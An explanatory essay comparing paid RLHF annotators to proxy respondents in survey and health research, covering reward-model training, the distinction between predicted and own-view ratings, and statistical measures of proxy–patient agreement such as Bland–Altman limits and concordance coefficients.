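# Annotators as stand-ins for users: what research on proxy reporting says about human feedback for AI

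## Who judges AI answers, and what survey researchers mean by a proxy

Human feedback is people's judgment of an AI system's outputs. Developers use it to train and test chatbots. Much of it comes from annotators, whom a developer or contractor pays to judge answers to questions that someone else usually asked. Survey and health researchers use a similar arrangement, in which a "proxy" answers on another person's behalf, and they have often checked proxies' answers against those of the people concerned.

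Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to word a message to a friend who is ill. The chatbot drafts two messages. One is brief and warm, and the other is twice as long, mentions the illness and offers to cook. Later, a stranger who is paid by the task reads the request and both drafts and picks the longer one. The stranger does not know how serious the illness is, how close the friends are, or what the user finally sent. The user never learns of the choice. Developers collect many such choices, which affect how the system later answers everyone.

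### From a choice to a trained model

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) breaks it into four steps. Annotators rank several outputs by some criterion, such as helpfulness. If more than one person ranked the same output, the developer merges the rankings, for instance by majority. The developer then trains a second model, called a reward model, to give any output a score that fits those rankings. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the AI system so that its outputs score higher.

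The third step has a simple mathematical core. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, trained the reward model for OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, by minimising this quantity, averaged over all compared pairs:

loss = −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

Here x is the request, y_w the reply that the annotator preferred, y_l the other reply, and r the score from the reward model. The function σ turns the gap between the two scores into a probability that an annotator would prefer y_w to y_l. A gap of zero gives 50%, a gap of one 73%, and a gap of two 88%. Training adjusts the scores so that these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. In the example, the score of the long message rises relative to the short one. Training treats the annotator's choice as the right answer, and the formula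 has no term for the user.

A fairly small set of human choices guides much of the training. The InstructGPT annotators ranked four to nine replies per request, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. The data for the reward model covered about 33,000 requests. For the last stage, the researchers used another 31,000 requests with no human labels. The reward model scored the replies, and a penalty kept the system from drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), skip the reward model and train the system directly on the recorded choices, which still come from paid annotators.

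Human feedback now comes from rubrics, which are written lists of criteria for grading an answer, as well as from comparisons. *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes the two as the dominant forms of supervision in fields where no automatic check can determine whether an answer is right. The person who writes a rubric decides in advance what a good answer should contain. If the answer is a message to a sick friend, that person may know no more about the friend than an annotator comparing answers would.

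### Who supplies the judgments

InstructGPT is old by the standards of the field, but OpenAI described its annotators in useful detail. The company hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Most spoke English and lived in the United States or Southeast Asia. A screening test favoured people who spotted harmful outputs and were sensitive to the preferences of different groups. Most of the requests they worked on came from customers trying out OpenAI's models. The contractors wrote others themselves, some based on uses that people had described when applying for access. To save money, the researchers had only one contractor judge most comparisons.

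Ouyang and colleagues told the contractors, whom they called labelers, to infer what the user wanted and to skip requests where the task was very unclear. They acknowledged that because the labelers "are not the users who generated the prompts", the intention a labeler read into a request could differ from the user's. The labelers also could not see the setting in which a reply would appear. The researchers at first asked them to mark whether an output was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how someone would use the text.

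Contractors also judged the finished system. They preferred the outputs of the largest InstructGPT model to those of its predecessor, GPT-3, in about 85% of comparisons, and a second group, who had supplied no training data, had similar preferences. This makes it unlikely that the system had merely learned the tastes of forty particular people. But we can't infer from this how often the customers would have agreed, because both groups were judging other people's requests.

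Disclosures from 2025 and 2026 give less detail. Several large developers now publish summaries of their training data using the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which is meant to set a common minimum of public information.

Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data used during reinforcement learning, chats from users who press a feedback button or otherwise allow the use of their data, and data from employees' use of internal versions. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 adds that the company engages workers through data work platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". So paid annotators were still choosing between answers for a leading developer in 2026.

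Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers the Gemini 3 Pro family and lists a similar mix: human-preference data, users' chats with the Gemini apps, and data directly from Google's workforce. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* also mentions human-preference data but does not specify whose preferences they are. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists interactions with ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, synthetic data, data from vendors, and examples of office and professional work that "experienced professionals" helped create. Neither this summary nor the account of data and training in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) identifies who judges the model's answers.

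The user data on these lists includes chats, which show what users asked but not what they thought of the replies. Some users do press a thumbs-down button, but Anthropic does not say whether those presses become preference labels.

Published research gives a better idea of the range of judges, though not of what the large laboratories do. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) used 16 experts with at least a master's degree to judge long research reports for an AI system that writes them. At least three experts compared each pair of reports, and the majority decided the label. Among other things, they had to consider how well a report met the query's information need. They are better able than a layperson to notice a bad argument, but not necessarily to know why somebody wanted the report.

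AI models also judge answers. To check its results, *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) had four AI models and three non-expert annotators compare the same 150 pairs of replies, and reported each group's majority verdict separately. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, people write principles that the system uses to improve its own outputs. Among the benchmarks listed in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), one takes its labels from a single person, another from a majority vote, another from upvotes on social media, and another from people and AI working together.

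The proportions in which the big developers combine these sources are unknown. In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) compare building a preference dataset to running a survey, where the choice of respondents can bias all the results that follow. They cite Chalkidis's finding that the makers of major models almost stopped reporting annotators' backgrounds or training after 2022. According to *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), a review of major RLHF papers found that most did not report in their methods how often annotators agreed with one another.

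### Proxies in surveys and in health research

In survey and health research, a proxy is a person, while machine-learning researchers use the word for a measurement. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls preference data a "proxy signal" because nobody can write down exactly what people want from an AI system.

The Current Population Survey, the source of monthly US employment figures, routinely relies on proxies. One household member aged 16 or over reports on the work of all the others in that age range. A 2008 supplement to the survey asked about visits to museums and concerts, and a spouse or partner supplied 5,926 of its 18,444 adult records. Triplett (2010), in *Can Your Spouse Accurately Report Your Activities?*, gives three reasons for accepting such answers.

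The first reason is that some people are too young, too old or too ill to respond, and a survey that leaves them out gives a biased picture of the population. The second is cost. One conversation can cover a whole household, so the same money buys a larger sample and a better response rate. The third is that the proxy sometimes knows more, as a parent may about a small child, or the person who pays the bills may about the family's finances.

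Developers use annotators mainly for the second reason. A chatbot's user can normally judge a reply, but a developer can brief a hired team, give it thousands of comparisons and get the results when they're needed. The third reason sometimes applies too. A doctor will catch a wrong dose that the patient who asked about it would have taken, and users' ratings have their own faults. Necessity matters less, although a developer who listened only to users willing to rate replies would also leave people out.

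*The use of proxies and proxy-reported measures* (Roydhouse, Cohen and colleagues, 2021), a review for the International Society for Quality of Life Research, sets out some finer distinctions from health research. Only the patient can supply a patient-reported outcome, and nobody else interprets the answer. The other three types differ in how much the reporter has to interpret, and in what capacity. The right-hand column of the table gives the nearest equivalent in AI feedback, though the match is loose in places.

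| Type of report | What it contains | Example | Nearest equivalent in AI feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient-reported | The patient's own account | A man rates his pain | The user rates the reply |
| Clinician-reported | A rating that draws on professional judgment | A doctor grades the severity of his illness | A physician checks a medical answer |
| Observer-reported | Signs and behaviour that another person can see | His daughter notes how often he cries | An annotator marks whether a reply keeps to two paragraphs |
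| Proxy-reported | An answer given in the patient's place | His daughter rates his pain as if she were him | An annotator picks the reply that the user would want |

The American and European medicines regulators both define a proxy as someone who answers "as if" they were the patient. Some researchers use the term more loosely and ask proxies for their own view instead of a prediction of the patient's answer. Published studies do not always report which they asked for. Of the 880 studies that Roydhouse and colleagues included, 54% used family members as proxies, 8% used health professionals, and 19% did not state the proxy's relationship to the patient. Dementia was the most common setting, at 30%. Self-report is still preferred whenever the patient can give it, and outsiders cannot directly observe pain, mood or quality of life.

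### How far the comparison carries

In both cases, one person has the need or experience, and another person with only part of the information answers for them. InstructGPT's contractors were told to work out what the user intended, which comes close to the regulators' definition of a proxy. The comparison fits best when a judgment depends on the user's situation, such as what the message was for, how close the friends are, or how much the user already knew. It matters much less for a misspelled name or a broken word limit, since anyone who reads the reply carefully can find those.

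The most obvious difference is that a health proxy usually knows the patient, most often as a relative. A daughter who rates her father's pain has watched him climb the stairs, whereas an annotator has only a paragraph of text from someone they will never meet. Errors in AI feedback may therefore differ in size from those found in health research. Annotators probably do worse on private matters, but only studies of annotators and users can show whether they do.

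It can also be unclear whom the annotator stands for. A patient's proxy answers for one identifiable person, but many of the people who sent requests to InstructGPT were customers building products for others. Ouyang and colleagues point out that these customers and the people who use their products may want different things. For example, a customer may want people to spend as long as possible on a platform, while those people may not want to.

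A deeper difference is that the user may have no existing preference for a proxy to report. A patient's pain exists before anyone asks about it, so a proxy can be wrong about it. But the user who wanted to write to a sick friend may have seen only one reply, and might form a preference between two drafts only when asked. That preference might also be different on another day. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) raise a related doubt about annotation in general, that the true value a label is supposed to capture may be unknown or contested, and that a single true value may not exist. I would not overstate this difference, because a patient asked about quality of life also has to form a judgment on the spot, and some facts about the user's situation, such as whether the friend wanted help with cooking, were settled before anyone asked.

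Finally, some annotators are not meant to speak for users. In one of the models Coyne distinguishes, they extend the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide. Such an annotator does the job correctly by marking down a reply that company policy rules out, even if the user would have loved it.

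## Deciding whose judgment is wanted and how to ask for it

An annotator's choice can be right or wrong only relative to somebody's judgment, so anyone who collects feedback first has to decide whose. In the example of the message to the sick friend, if the developer wants to know which draft suits the user, the annotator should try to work out which one the user would pick. If the developer wants to know how the message will be received, the friend's judgment counts, even though the friend has never used the chatbot. If the developer wants to know whether a chatbot should write such messages at all, they may want to ask a sample of the public. The same annotator could properly give a different answer about the same two drafts in each case.

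The choice also affects whom to hire. Coyne argues that annotators who extend the designers' judgment should be people likely to reproduce it. Annotators who supply evidence should know the subject, and the developer may exclude those who don't. If annotators instead have the authority to decide for a population, they must be a random, representative sample of it, because nothing else entitles them to decide. An annotator who stands in for a user mostly supplies evidence about what that user would want.

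### When the person affected is not the user

In offensive-speech labelling, a lot can depend on whose judgment is used. Annotators mark posts as offensive or not, and developers use these labels to train a classifier that decides which posts a platform hides. Developers usually take the majority view. But the people with the most at stake are often members of the group that a post insults, who may be a small part of the annotator pool.

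Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, seek the judgment of the group a statement may demean, because a demeaning statement affects that group most and its members probably have the most relevant experience of the harm. They claim only that a majority vote hides the cases where this group disagrees, not that every dissenting annotator is better informed.

One part of their system predicts which group a comment targets. The other predicts the rating a particular annotator would give, using the comment, the annotator's demographic details and their answers to a short survey about life online. Together, the two parts estimate how offensive members of the targeted group would find the comment on a five-point scale. The system's average error on the group's mean rating was 0.59 points, compared with 0.76 for a baseline that used only the text. For individual members'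 ratings, the average error was 0.73, compared with 0.89 for the baseline.

That is a real gain, but an error of more than half a point is still large on a five-point scale. The system also often misidentifies the group. In 100 comments that the researchers labelled by hand, it identified exactly the right groups for 58% and at least some of them for 81%. Since only five annotators rated each comment, the "group's rating" can come from one or two people. Fleisig and colleagues call such modelling "no substitute for adequate representation" and suggest using it to find comments to ask the community about directly.

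Even if we could predict the targeted group's average rating perfectly, we would still have to infer how the person a comment is about would judge it. A member of the group who rates a comment about somebody else is still a proxy for that person, though probably a better one than most.

### Two gaps between a proxy and a patient

A proxy for a particular person can either predict that person's answer (a predicted rating) or give a personal opinion (an own-view rating). The questions used to get these ratings can look almost alike. *Informal carers’ perception on perspective taking when reporting as proxies* (Dagne, Doherty and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "How much pain do you think the patient is experiencing?", which elicits the carer's own view. Getting a prediction requires asking how much pain the patient would report if able to communicate.

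Pickard and Knight set out the standard framework for this in 2005. They define two gaps:

- The inter-rater gap is the difference between the patient's self-report and the proxy's predicted rating.
- The intra-proxy gap is the difference between the proxy's predicted rating and the same proxy's own-view rating.

If S is the self-report, P the predicted rating and O the own-view rating, the total difference between patient and proxy splits exactly in two:

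S − O = (S − P) + (P − O)

Suppose a father rates his quality of life at 70 out of 100. His daughter thinks he would say 62, but she would rate it at 50 herself. The 20-point difference between their own ratings is made up of an 8-point inter-rater gap (70 to 62) and a 12-point intra-proxy gap (62 to 50).

The 8 points are a mistake about her father. She might do better if she saw him more often or knew what he enjoys, or the researcher could find someone who knows him better. Rewording the question won't help, because she was already trying to give his answer. The 12 points arise because she gives a lower number than she knows he would. A researcher who wants his answer can remove that difference by asking her what he would say. A researcher who suspects that he plays down his troubles may prefer to keep that difference, since her lower rating could include something his leaves out.

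The two gaps can also cancel. If the daughter's own view were 71, it would differ from her father's by one point. Researchers who asked only for her own view would then count her as an excellent proxy, even though her prediction of his answer would still be off by 8 points.

Annotators can have either gap too. An annotator who dislikes long messages but can tell that this user wants one has an intra-proxy gap. Another who wrongly assumes that the user wants a short message has an inter-rater gap. Both may pick the shorter draft, so the recorded choice doesn't show which gap was involved.

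Researchers don't always use the terms this strictly. *Self-reported quality of life in progressive cognitive decline* follows the definitions above, but the largest review of the subject uses "inter-rater gap" for any difference between self-report and proxy report, even when proxies rate from their own point of view.

### What the wording changes in dementia research

*Understanding the influence of different proxy perspectives* (Engel, Sokolova and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 96 articles in which people with dementia and their proxies, mostly family carers, used the same questionnaire to rate the quality of life of the person with dementia. The articles yielded 635 pairs of average scores. Proxies gave their own view in 79% of the pairs and predicted the person's answers in 10%. In the remaining 11%, the reviewers could not establish which the proxies had been asked to do.

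To combine different questionnaires, the reviewers divided each difference between self-reports and proxy reports by the standard deviation of the scores, which gives a standardised mean difference. This difference was 0.532 (95% confidence interval 0.456 to 0.609) when proxies gave their own view, and 0.250 (0.116 to 0.384) when they predicted the person's answer. Proxies usually rated the person's quality of life lower than the person did.

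Proxies' predictions were about twice as close to patients' own scores as proxies' own views were, but most of this evidence compares different studies that used different questionnaires. On DEMQOL, a dementia questionnaire where proxies predict the patient's answers, they gave slightly higher scores than patients did. On QOL-AD, where proxies normally give their own view, they gave lower scores. Some of the pooled gap between predictions and own views may therefore come from the questionnaire rather than the viewpoint. The pooled figures also average signed differences, so studies where proxies guessed too high offset studies where they guessed too low, which makes predictions look more accurate than they are case by case. On QOL-AD alone, the average difference from patients' scores was nearly the same for own views (4.18 points) and predictions (4.30 points), though the prediction figure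 comes from only three studies.

Studies that put both questions to proxies give better evidence about wording. Engel and colleagues found two that also had self-reports, one by Bosboom and colleagues (2012) and one by Leontjevas and colleagues (2016). Their averages split in the same way as the father and daughter's numbers:

| Study and scale | Self-report | Predicted | Own view | Inter-rater gap | Intra-proxy gap |
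|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bosboom, QOL-AD | 34.7 | 32.1 | 29.5 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Leontjevas, EQ-5D-3L (a general health questionnaire) | 0.609 | 0.555 | 0.492 | 0.054 | 0.063 |
| Leontjevas, EQ VAS (a single rating of overall health) | 65.37 | 65.15 | 64.42 | 0.22 | 0.73 |

On both questionnaires, asking for a prediction removed about half of the difference. On the single rating there was little to remove.

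Egan (2019), in *Do Intra-Proxy Gaps Emerge When Family Caregivers Assess QOL From Different Perspectives?*, found the same shift in 36 family carers. They completed the QOL-AD questionnaire first without being told whose viewpoint to take, then as they imagined the person with dementia would. Scores were higher the second time in 11 of 13 areas of life. Every carer answered in that order, so some of the change could come from doing the questionnaire twice.

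Asking proxies to predict a patient's answers removes some of the bias in their average ratings but leaves a great deal of disagreement about individual patients. Six of the studies in Engel's review reported the intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement between paired scores on which values under 0.5 usually count as poor. It was 0.36 for predictions and 0.26 for proxies' own views. However, Dagne and colleagues cite an earlier study in which proxies' own views agreed better with patients than predictions did on some subscales.

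The wording matters most when proxy answers end up in the same dataset as self-reports. *Examining interrater agreement between self-report and proxy-report responses*, on an Australian questionnaire for people in aged care, makes this point about the country's quality indicators. Some residents, such as those with severe dementia, cannot answer for themselves. If their proxies give their own views, a care home's ranking could depend on how many of its residents needed a proxy. A developer who pools users' ratings with annotators' ratings faces a similar problem.

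### What carers make of the two questions

A proxy also has to be willing and able to answer the question as asked. Dagne and colleagues surveyed unpaid carers about which viewpoint was most useful for telling health professionals about someone's condition. The samples were small, and the researchers asked about usefulness, not accuracy.

| What the carer reports on | Carers | Prediction | Own view | Either | Neither |
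|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symptoms of multiple sclerosis | 55 | 24% | 35% | 27% | 15% |
| Pain in dementia | 29 | 38% | 24% | 35% | 3% |
| Physical function in dementia | 33 | 27% | 27% | 39% | 6% |

No viewpoint won a majority anywhere, and for pain, "prediction" and "either" differed by only one carer. The carers' reasons are more informative than the percentages. Those who favoured prediction thought that the patient's experience should come first. "Her experience of pain rather than mine was most relevant," one wrote. Those who favoured their own view often said that they could not honestly predict the patient's answer, because they could describe what they saw but not what their partner or father felt. Some carers of people with multiple sclerosis added that the patient could already speak for themselves, so the carer's own view was more useful than an imitation of the patient's.

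Carers cited knowing the person well as a reason for both viewpoints. An annotator doesn't know the user well, and is in much the same position as the carers who said they could only guess.

Proxies also don't necessarily follow the instructions. One carer in the survey took "their shoes" to mean the health professional's. Dagne and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which proxies drifted from one viewpoint to the other unless someone reminded them.

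One way round this is to ask for both answers. *Developing a proxy version of the Adult social care outcome toolkit (ASCOT)* describes a version of a British questionnaire on quality of life in social care that puts the two questions side by side. People could keep the viewpoints apart, and they found the questionnaire more acceptable because proxies could state their own opinion without passing it off as the other person's. This approach requires a second question for every item, and somebody has to decide beforehand which answer to use when they differ.

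### What annotators are told to do

Instructions to annotators differ in the same way, but they are seldom as explicit as a health questionnaire. A clear example comes from Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons that Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) collected at Meta for *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. Under the heading "Personal Opinion Only", the instructions tell annotators, "Do not consider what you think the company or others might value." This asks annotators to rate by their own views and rules out predicting other people's.

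It suits the dataset's purpose, which is to record how preferences vary among people in five countries. Many of the conversations also had no absent user whose judgment annotators could predict. A language model that the researchers had asked to imitate users wrote some of the opening requests, and the annotators wrote the rest, along with all the follow-up messages. When annotators judge replies to their own messages, they are close to being users, although they are paid to write those messages.

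The same instruction would be a poor choice for a developer who wants to know whether a reply satisfied the user who asked for it, because annotators following it would ignore the user's satisfaction. The instruction given to InstructGPT's contractors, who had to infer what the user wanted, suits that purpose better.

Own-view ratings also describe only the people who happen to give them. Before the experiment described in the next part, the researchers ran a pilot with 117 American crowd workers, of whom 66% were Democrats, 23% Republicans and 11% Independents. If a developer had asked this group for their personal opinions and treated the results as the public's view, those results would mostly have reflected the opinions of Democrats.

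Other protocols ask annotators to apply an external rubric. Zhang and colleagues note that so-called preference data often comes from this kind of annotation. These labels record the rubric writer's judgment as well as the annotator's reading of the rubric. Under a rule that shorter is better, a hundred annotators may agree on the brief draft of the sick-friend message even if none of them prefers it or thinks the user would.

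Some wordings fall between asking for a predicted rating and asking for the annotator's own view. Google's search raters, for example, had to choose as if they had issued the query themselves. An annotator can follow that instruction by imagining the other person, including their tastes, which gives a predicted rating. Or they can imagine only the other person's task and keep their own tastes and knowledge, which gives something closer to their own view. An annotator who knows a lot about cancer treatment will want a different answer from the frightened relative who typed the question, even while pretending to have typed it.

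### Can strangers predict each other?

Most proxies in the dementia studies were relatives. The closest test of proxies who have never met the people they speak for is vicarious annotation, in which raters label an item on behalf of a group they do not belong to.

*Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers* (Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues, 2023) was the first such study on political comments. It used 2,310 YouTube comments on videos from CNN, Fox News and MSNBC, including 600 that mentioned abortion and 600 that mentioned guns. About 20 crowd workers rated each comment, including at least six Democrats, six Republicans and six Independents. Each worker said how offensive they found the comment and how offensive people of the other two affiliations would find it. The researchers then compared each group's majority verdict with the other groups' predictions of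 it.

The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two sets of labels match no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they match perfectly. Because everyone gave both their own view and a prediction of the target group's view, the figures also show whether the predictions came closer to the group's view than the raters' own views did.

| Raters | Target group | General comments: own view | General comments: prediction | Abortion comments: own view | Abortion comments: prediction |
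|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | Democrats | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| Independents | Democrats | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Democrats | Republicans | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.05 | −0.01 |
| Independents | Republicans | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| Democrats | Independents | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.03 | −0.04 |
| Republicans | Independents | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.18 |

On general comments, asking raters for a prediction made almost no difference to agreement. On abortion, it lowered agreement for every pair. Independents, for instance, would have represented Republicans better by saying what they found offensive than by trying to guess what Republicans did. On guns, agreement was close to zero whichever question the raters answered.

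The abortion comments also show why agreement among annotators is weak evidence that they are right. Independents and Republicans agreed fairly well with each other about what Democrats would find offensive, with a kappa of 0.57, yet neither group's predictions matched the Democrats' own judgments better than chance. Both groups seem to have shared a mistaken picture of Democrats, and adding more raters with the same picture would not have corrected it.

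Still, some of the error in predicting another group's ratings comes from disagreement within that group rather than a failure to understand it. Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2024), in *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective*, reanalysed the data using individual ratings. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, Democrats' agreement with one another was only 0.176. When Independents predicted Democrats' ratings, their agreement with Democrats was 0.183 on a closely related measure. By that standard, an Independent's guess was about as good a guide to a Democrat's rating as another Democrat's rating was.

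The two analyses also differ on who predicts worst. Weerasooriya and colleagues find that Republicans do, while Pandita and colleagues find Democrats the most isolated and Independents the best at predicting others. The differences are small enough that the ranking depends on the measure, so hiring annotators based on it would be unwise.

Neither kappa nor these other scores show whether raters expect too much offence or too little. In a single example from Weerasooriya and colleagues, Republicans took offence at a comment calling for Trump's imprisonment and wrongly expected Independents to feel the same. Solomon, Hall and colleagues (2024) report in *Illusory Interparty Disagreement* that partisans make the opposite mistake, because they agree on which hate speech to censor but do not know it. If people sometimes overestimate how alike they are and sometimes how different, a developer can't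 fix predicted ratings by shifting them all in one direction.

Asking for a prediction seems to help when the proxy knows the person, as most carers do, and to do little when the proxy has only a label such as "Republican". Annotators are somewhere in between, because they don't know the user but may be able to tell from the request what the user is trying to do, how much they know and how worried they are.

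### Questions a labelling instruction has to settle

"Which reply is better?" leaves annotators to decide for themselves whose judgment they are giving, and different annotators will decide differently. A usable instruction answers at least these questions:

1. Whose judgment should the label record? It could be the user's, that of someone the reply affects, the public's or the developer's. If the developer wants more than one, each needs its own label.
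2. Should the annotator predict that judgment, give a personal view or apply a rule? "Put yourself in the user's place" does not settle this, because it leaves open whose tastes and knowledge the annotator should bring.
3. What may the annotator assume about the person? Without guidance, one annotator will picture an expert and another a teenager. Earlier messages in the conversation, where the developer can share them, are better than imagination.
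4. What happens when the person would choose a reply that the annotator knows to be wrong? A patient might like a reassuring answer that contains a dangerous dose. A separate question about accuracy lets the annotator report the error and still predict the patient's choice honestly.
5. What should an annotator do who cannot tell what the person would want? InstructGPT's contractors could skip unclear requests. A forced guess goes into the training data looking exactly like a confident answer.
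6. How will the developer know which question the annotator actually answered? Reminders during the task help, and so does asking annotators afterwards which viewpoint they took. The exact wording should stay with the labels, so that nobody later mistakes a personal opinion for a prediction of what the user wanted.

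## Measuring how far observers and users disagree

Once an instruction settles whose judgment a label should record, a researcher can check the label by having the user and the annotator judge the same reply. Across thousands of replies, the researcher needs a measure to summarise the differences, and the half-dozen in common use can give very different impressions of the same data.

These measures are easiest to follow with real scores. Caramanna, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *Neurocognitive impairment and patient-proxy agreement on health-related quality of life evaluations*, studied 500 people whose high-grade glioma, an aggressive brain tumour, had come back after treatment. Each patient named a partner or someone else close to them as a proxy. Patient and proxy filled in the same two questionnaires, which give scores from 0 to 100 on 26 aspects of health and daily life. The proxies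 had to answer as they thought the patient would, so their scores were predicted ratings.

### Averages and individuals

The simplest measure is the mean difference:

mean difference = average of (proxy's score − patient's score)

The mean difference between proxy and patient scores estimates bias. On global health, the patient's overall rating, it was only −0.25 points because some proxies guessed far too high, others guessed far too low, and the errors cancelled. Only 25.2% of pairs gave the same score, and 25.6% were more than 20 points apart, so the small mean difference does not show that the proxies were good substitutes for patients.

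Bland and Altman (1986), in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, proposed a measure that keeps those errors in view. It uses the standard deviation (SD) of the differences, which describes how widely they scatter around their mean:

limits of agreement = mean difference ± 1.96 × SD of the differences

If the differences follow a bell curve, about 95% of them fall between the two limits. For global health, the SD of the differences was 21.17, so the limits are −0.25 ± 41.5, or about −42 to +41. If a patient answered 60, a proxy's answer of 20 or 100 would fall within these limits.

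How much disagreement is acceptable depends on the use. Researchers who need only the average global health of 500 patients would lose little by asking the proxies, but a doctor who wants to know how one patient feels could be badly misled. Bland and Altman recommend deciding how large a difference would matter before looking at the data. In one of their examples, two devices for measuring oxygen in the blood differed by 0.42 percentage points on average, with limits of agreement of −2.0 and 2.8. The bias was real but too small to affect treatment. Two meters for measuring how fast people can breathe out had almost no bias (2.1 litres a minute), but their limits of about −80 and +76 were unacceptably wide.

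The percentage of pairs inside these limits doesn't measure agreement, because the limits are calculated from the same pairs and will contain about 95% of them however wide they are. Caramanna and colleagues report this percentage and seem to count a scale as showing agreement when it reaches 95%. By that standard, emotional functioning shows agreement even though its limits run from −47 to +34.

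The table gives four of the 26 scales. Higher scores mean better functioning on the first three and more symptoms on the last.

| Scale | Mean difference | SD of differences | Standardised difference | Limits of agreement | Concordance | More than 20 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global health | −0.25 | 21.17 | −0.01 | −42 to +41 | 0.50 | 25.6% |
| Emotional functioning | −6.18 | 20.67 | −0.30 | −47 to +34 | 0.60 | 30.8% |
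| Physical functioning | −2.90 | 17.17 | −0.17 | −37 to +31 | 0.74 | 16.8% |
| Diarrhoea | +1.54 | 17.12 | +0.09 | −32 to +35 | 0.40 | 13.6% |

The last column is also flawed because it depends on how many scores a scale allows. On insomnia, 59.2% of pairs matched exactly, 39.6% were more than 20 points apart, and none were in between. The insomnia scale has so few possible answers that a difference of one step counts as a large disagreement.

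The standardised difference makes biases on different scales easier to compare:

standardised difference = mean difference ÷ SD of the differences

van der Linden, Kragt and colleagues (2008), in *Longitudinal proxy measurements in multiple sclerosis*, treat 0.2 as a small bias, 0.5 as moderate and 0.8 as large. The emotional functioning bias of 6.18 points comes to 0.30. This measure says nothing about how wide the disagreement is, and it can mislead about bias too. In their own study of 56 couples, partners overstated the psychological impact of the disease by 8.9 points and its physical impact by 4.8. The standardised figures were much closer together, at 0.5 and 0.4, because the differences on the psychological scale were also more scattered. Some researchers, including those behind the dementia review described earlier, divide by the SD of the scores instead of the SD of the differences,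 so their figures are not directly comparable with these.

A significance test can't replace these measures, because it can miss a disagreement simply because the study is small. Caramanna and colleagues split their patients into 94 who passed all six tests of memory, attention and fluency and 406 who failed at least one. Proxies underrated physical functioning by 2.83 points in the unimpaired group and 2.92 in the impaired group. The difference between proxy and patient ratings was statistically significant only in the impaired group, which had four times as many people.

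### Correlation and its relatives

Many studies report a correlation instead, usually Pearson's r. It is 1 when the pairs of scores lie exactly on any rising straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation. This means r would be 1 even if every daughter rated her father exactly 20 points too low. The two breathing meters had a correlation of 0.94, even though their readings for the same person differed by up to 80 litres a minute.

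The intraclass correlation can take bias into account. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, explain it as the share of all the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the people rated. Variance is the square of the SD, and there are two main versions:

absolute agreement = variance between people ÷ (variance between people + bias variance + noise variance)

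consistency = variance between people ÷ (variance between people + noise variance)

For the daughters who are all 20 points too low, consistency is 1 but absolute agreement is lower. Liljequist and colleagues recommend reporting both when they differ, because a gap between them is a sign of bias. Absolute agreement can still be high when bias is present. For the physical impact of multiple sclerosis it was 0.86, above the 0.80 that researchers usually hope for, even though partners overstated the impact by 4.8 points.

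Caramanna and colleagues used a close relative, Lin's concordance correlation. *A robust permutation test for the concordance correlation coefficient* gives its formula:

concordance = 2 × covariance ÷ (variance of patients' scores + variance of proxies' scores + (difference in means)²)

The covariance measures how much the two sets of scores rise and fall together. The concordance coefficient equals Pearson's r multiplied by a factor that drops below 1 when the two sets differ in average or spread. Realistic biases often lower this factor only slightly. For example, removing the entire six-point bias on emotional functioning would raise its concordance only from 0.60 to about 0.62, according to a back-calculation from the published figures.

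All these coefficients also depend on how much the people being rated differ from one another. The differences between patients and proxies had almost the same SD for physical functioning and diarrhoea, about 17 points, but the concordance was 0.74 for physical functioning and 0.40 for diarrhoea. Most patients had no diarrhoea, so there was little variation for proxies to track. Emotional functioning has a higher concordance than global health, despite its larger bias, because patients varied more on it. A developer who tests annotators on a mixture of excellent and terrible replies will get a higher coefficient than one who tests them on replies of similar quality, even if the annotators are no better at the job.

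If patients' and proxies' global health scores were about equally spread out, a concordance of 0.50 without bias means that the proxies' typical error was as large as the error from giving every patient the average score of 63. The proxies' scores were still informative, since they tended to be higher for patients who felt better. But a researcher would estimate individual patients' scores more accurately by moving each proxy's score halfway towards the average, which would cut the typical error by about 13%.

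Labels such as "moderate" hide how far apart individual pairs can be. Caramanna and colleagues call concordance between 0.41 and 0.60 moderate, and conclude that the agreement they found would allow reliance on proxies. That may be fair for group averages, or when the alternative is no data. It is hard to defend for individual patients when a quarter of the pairs differ by more than 20 points.

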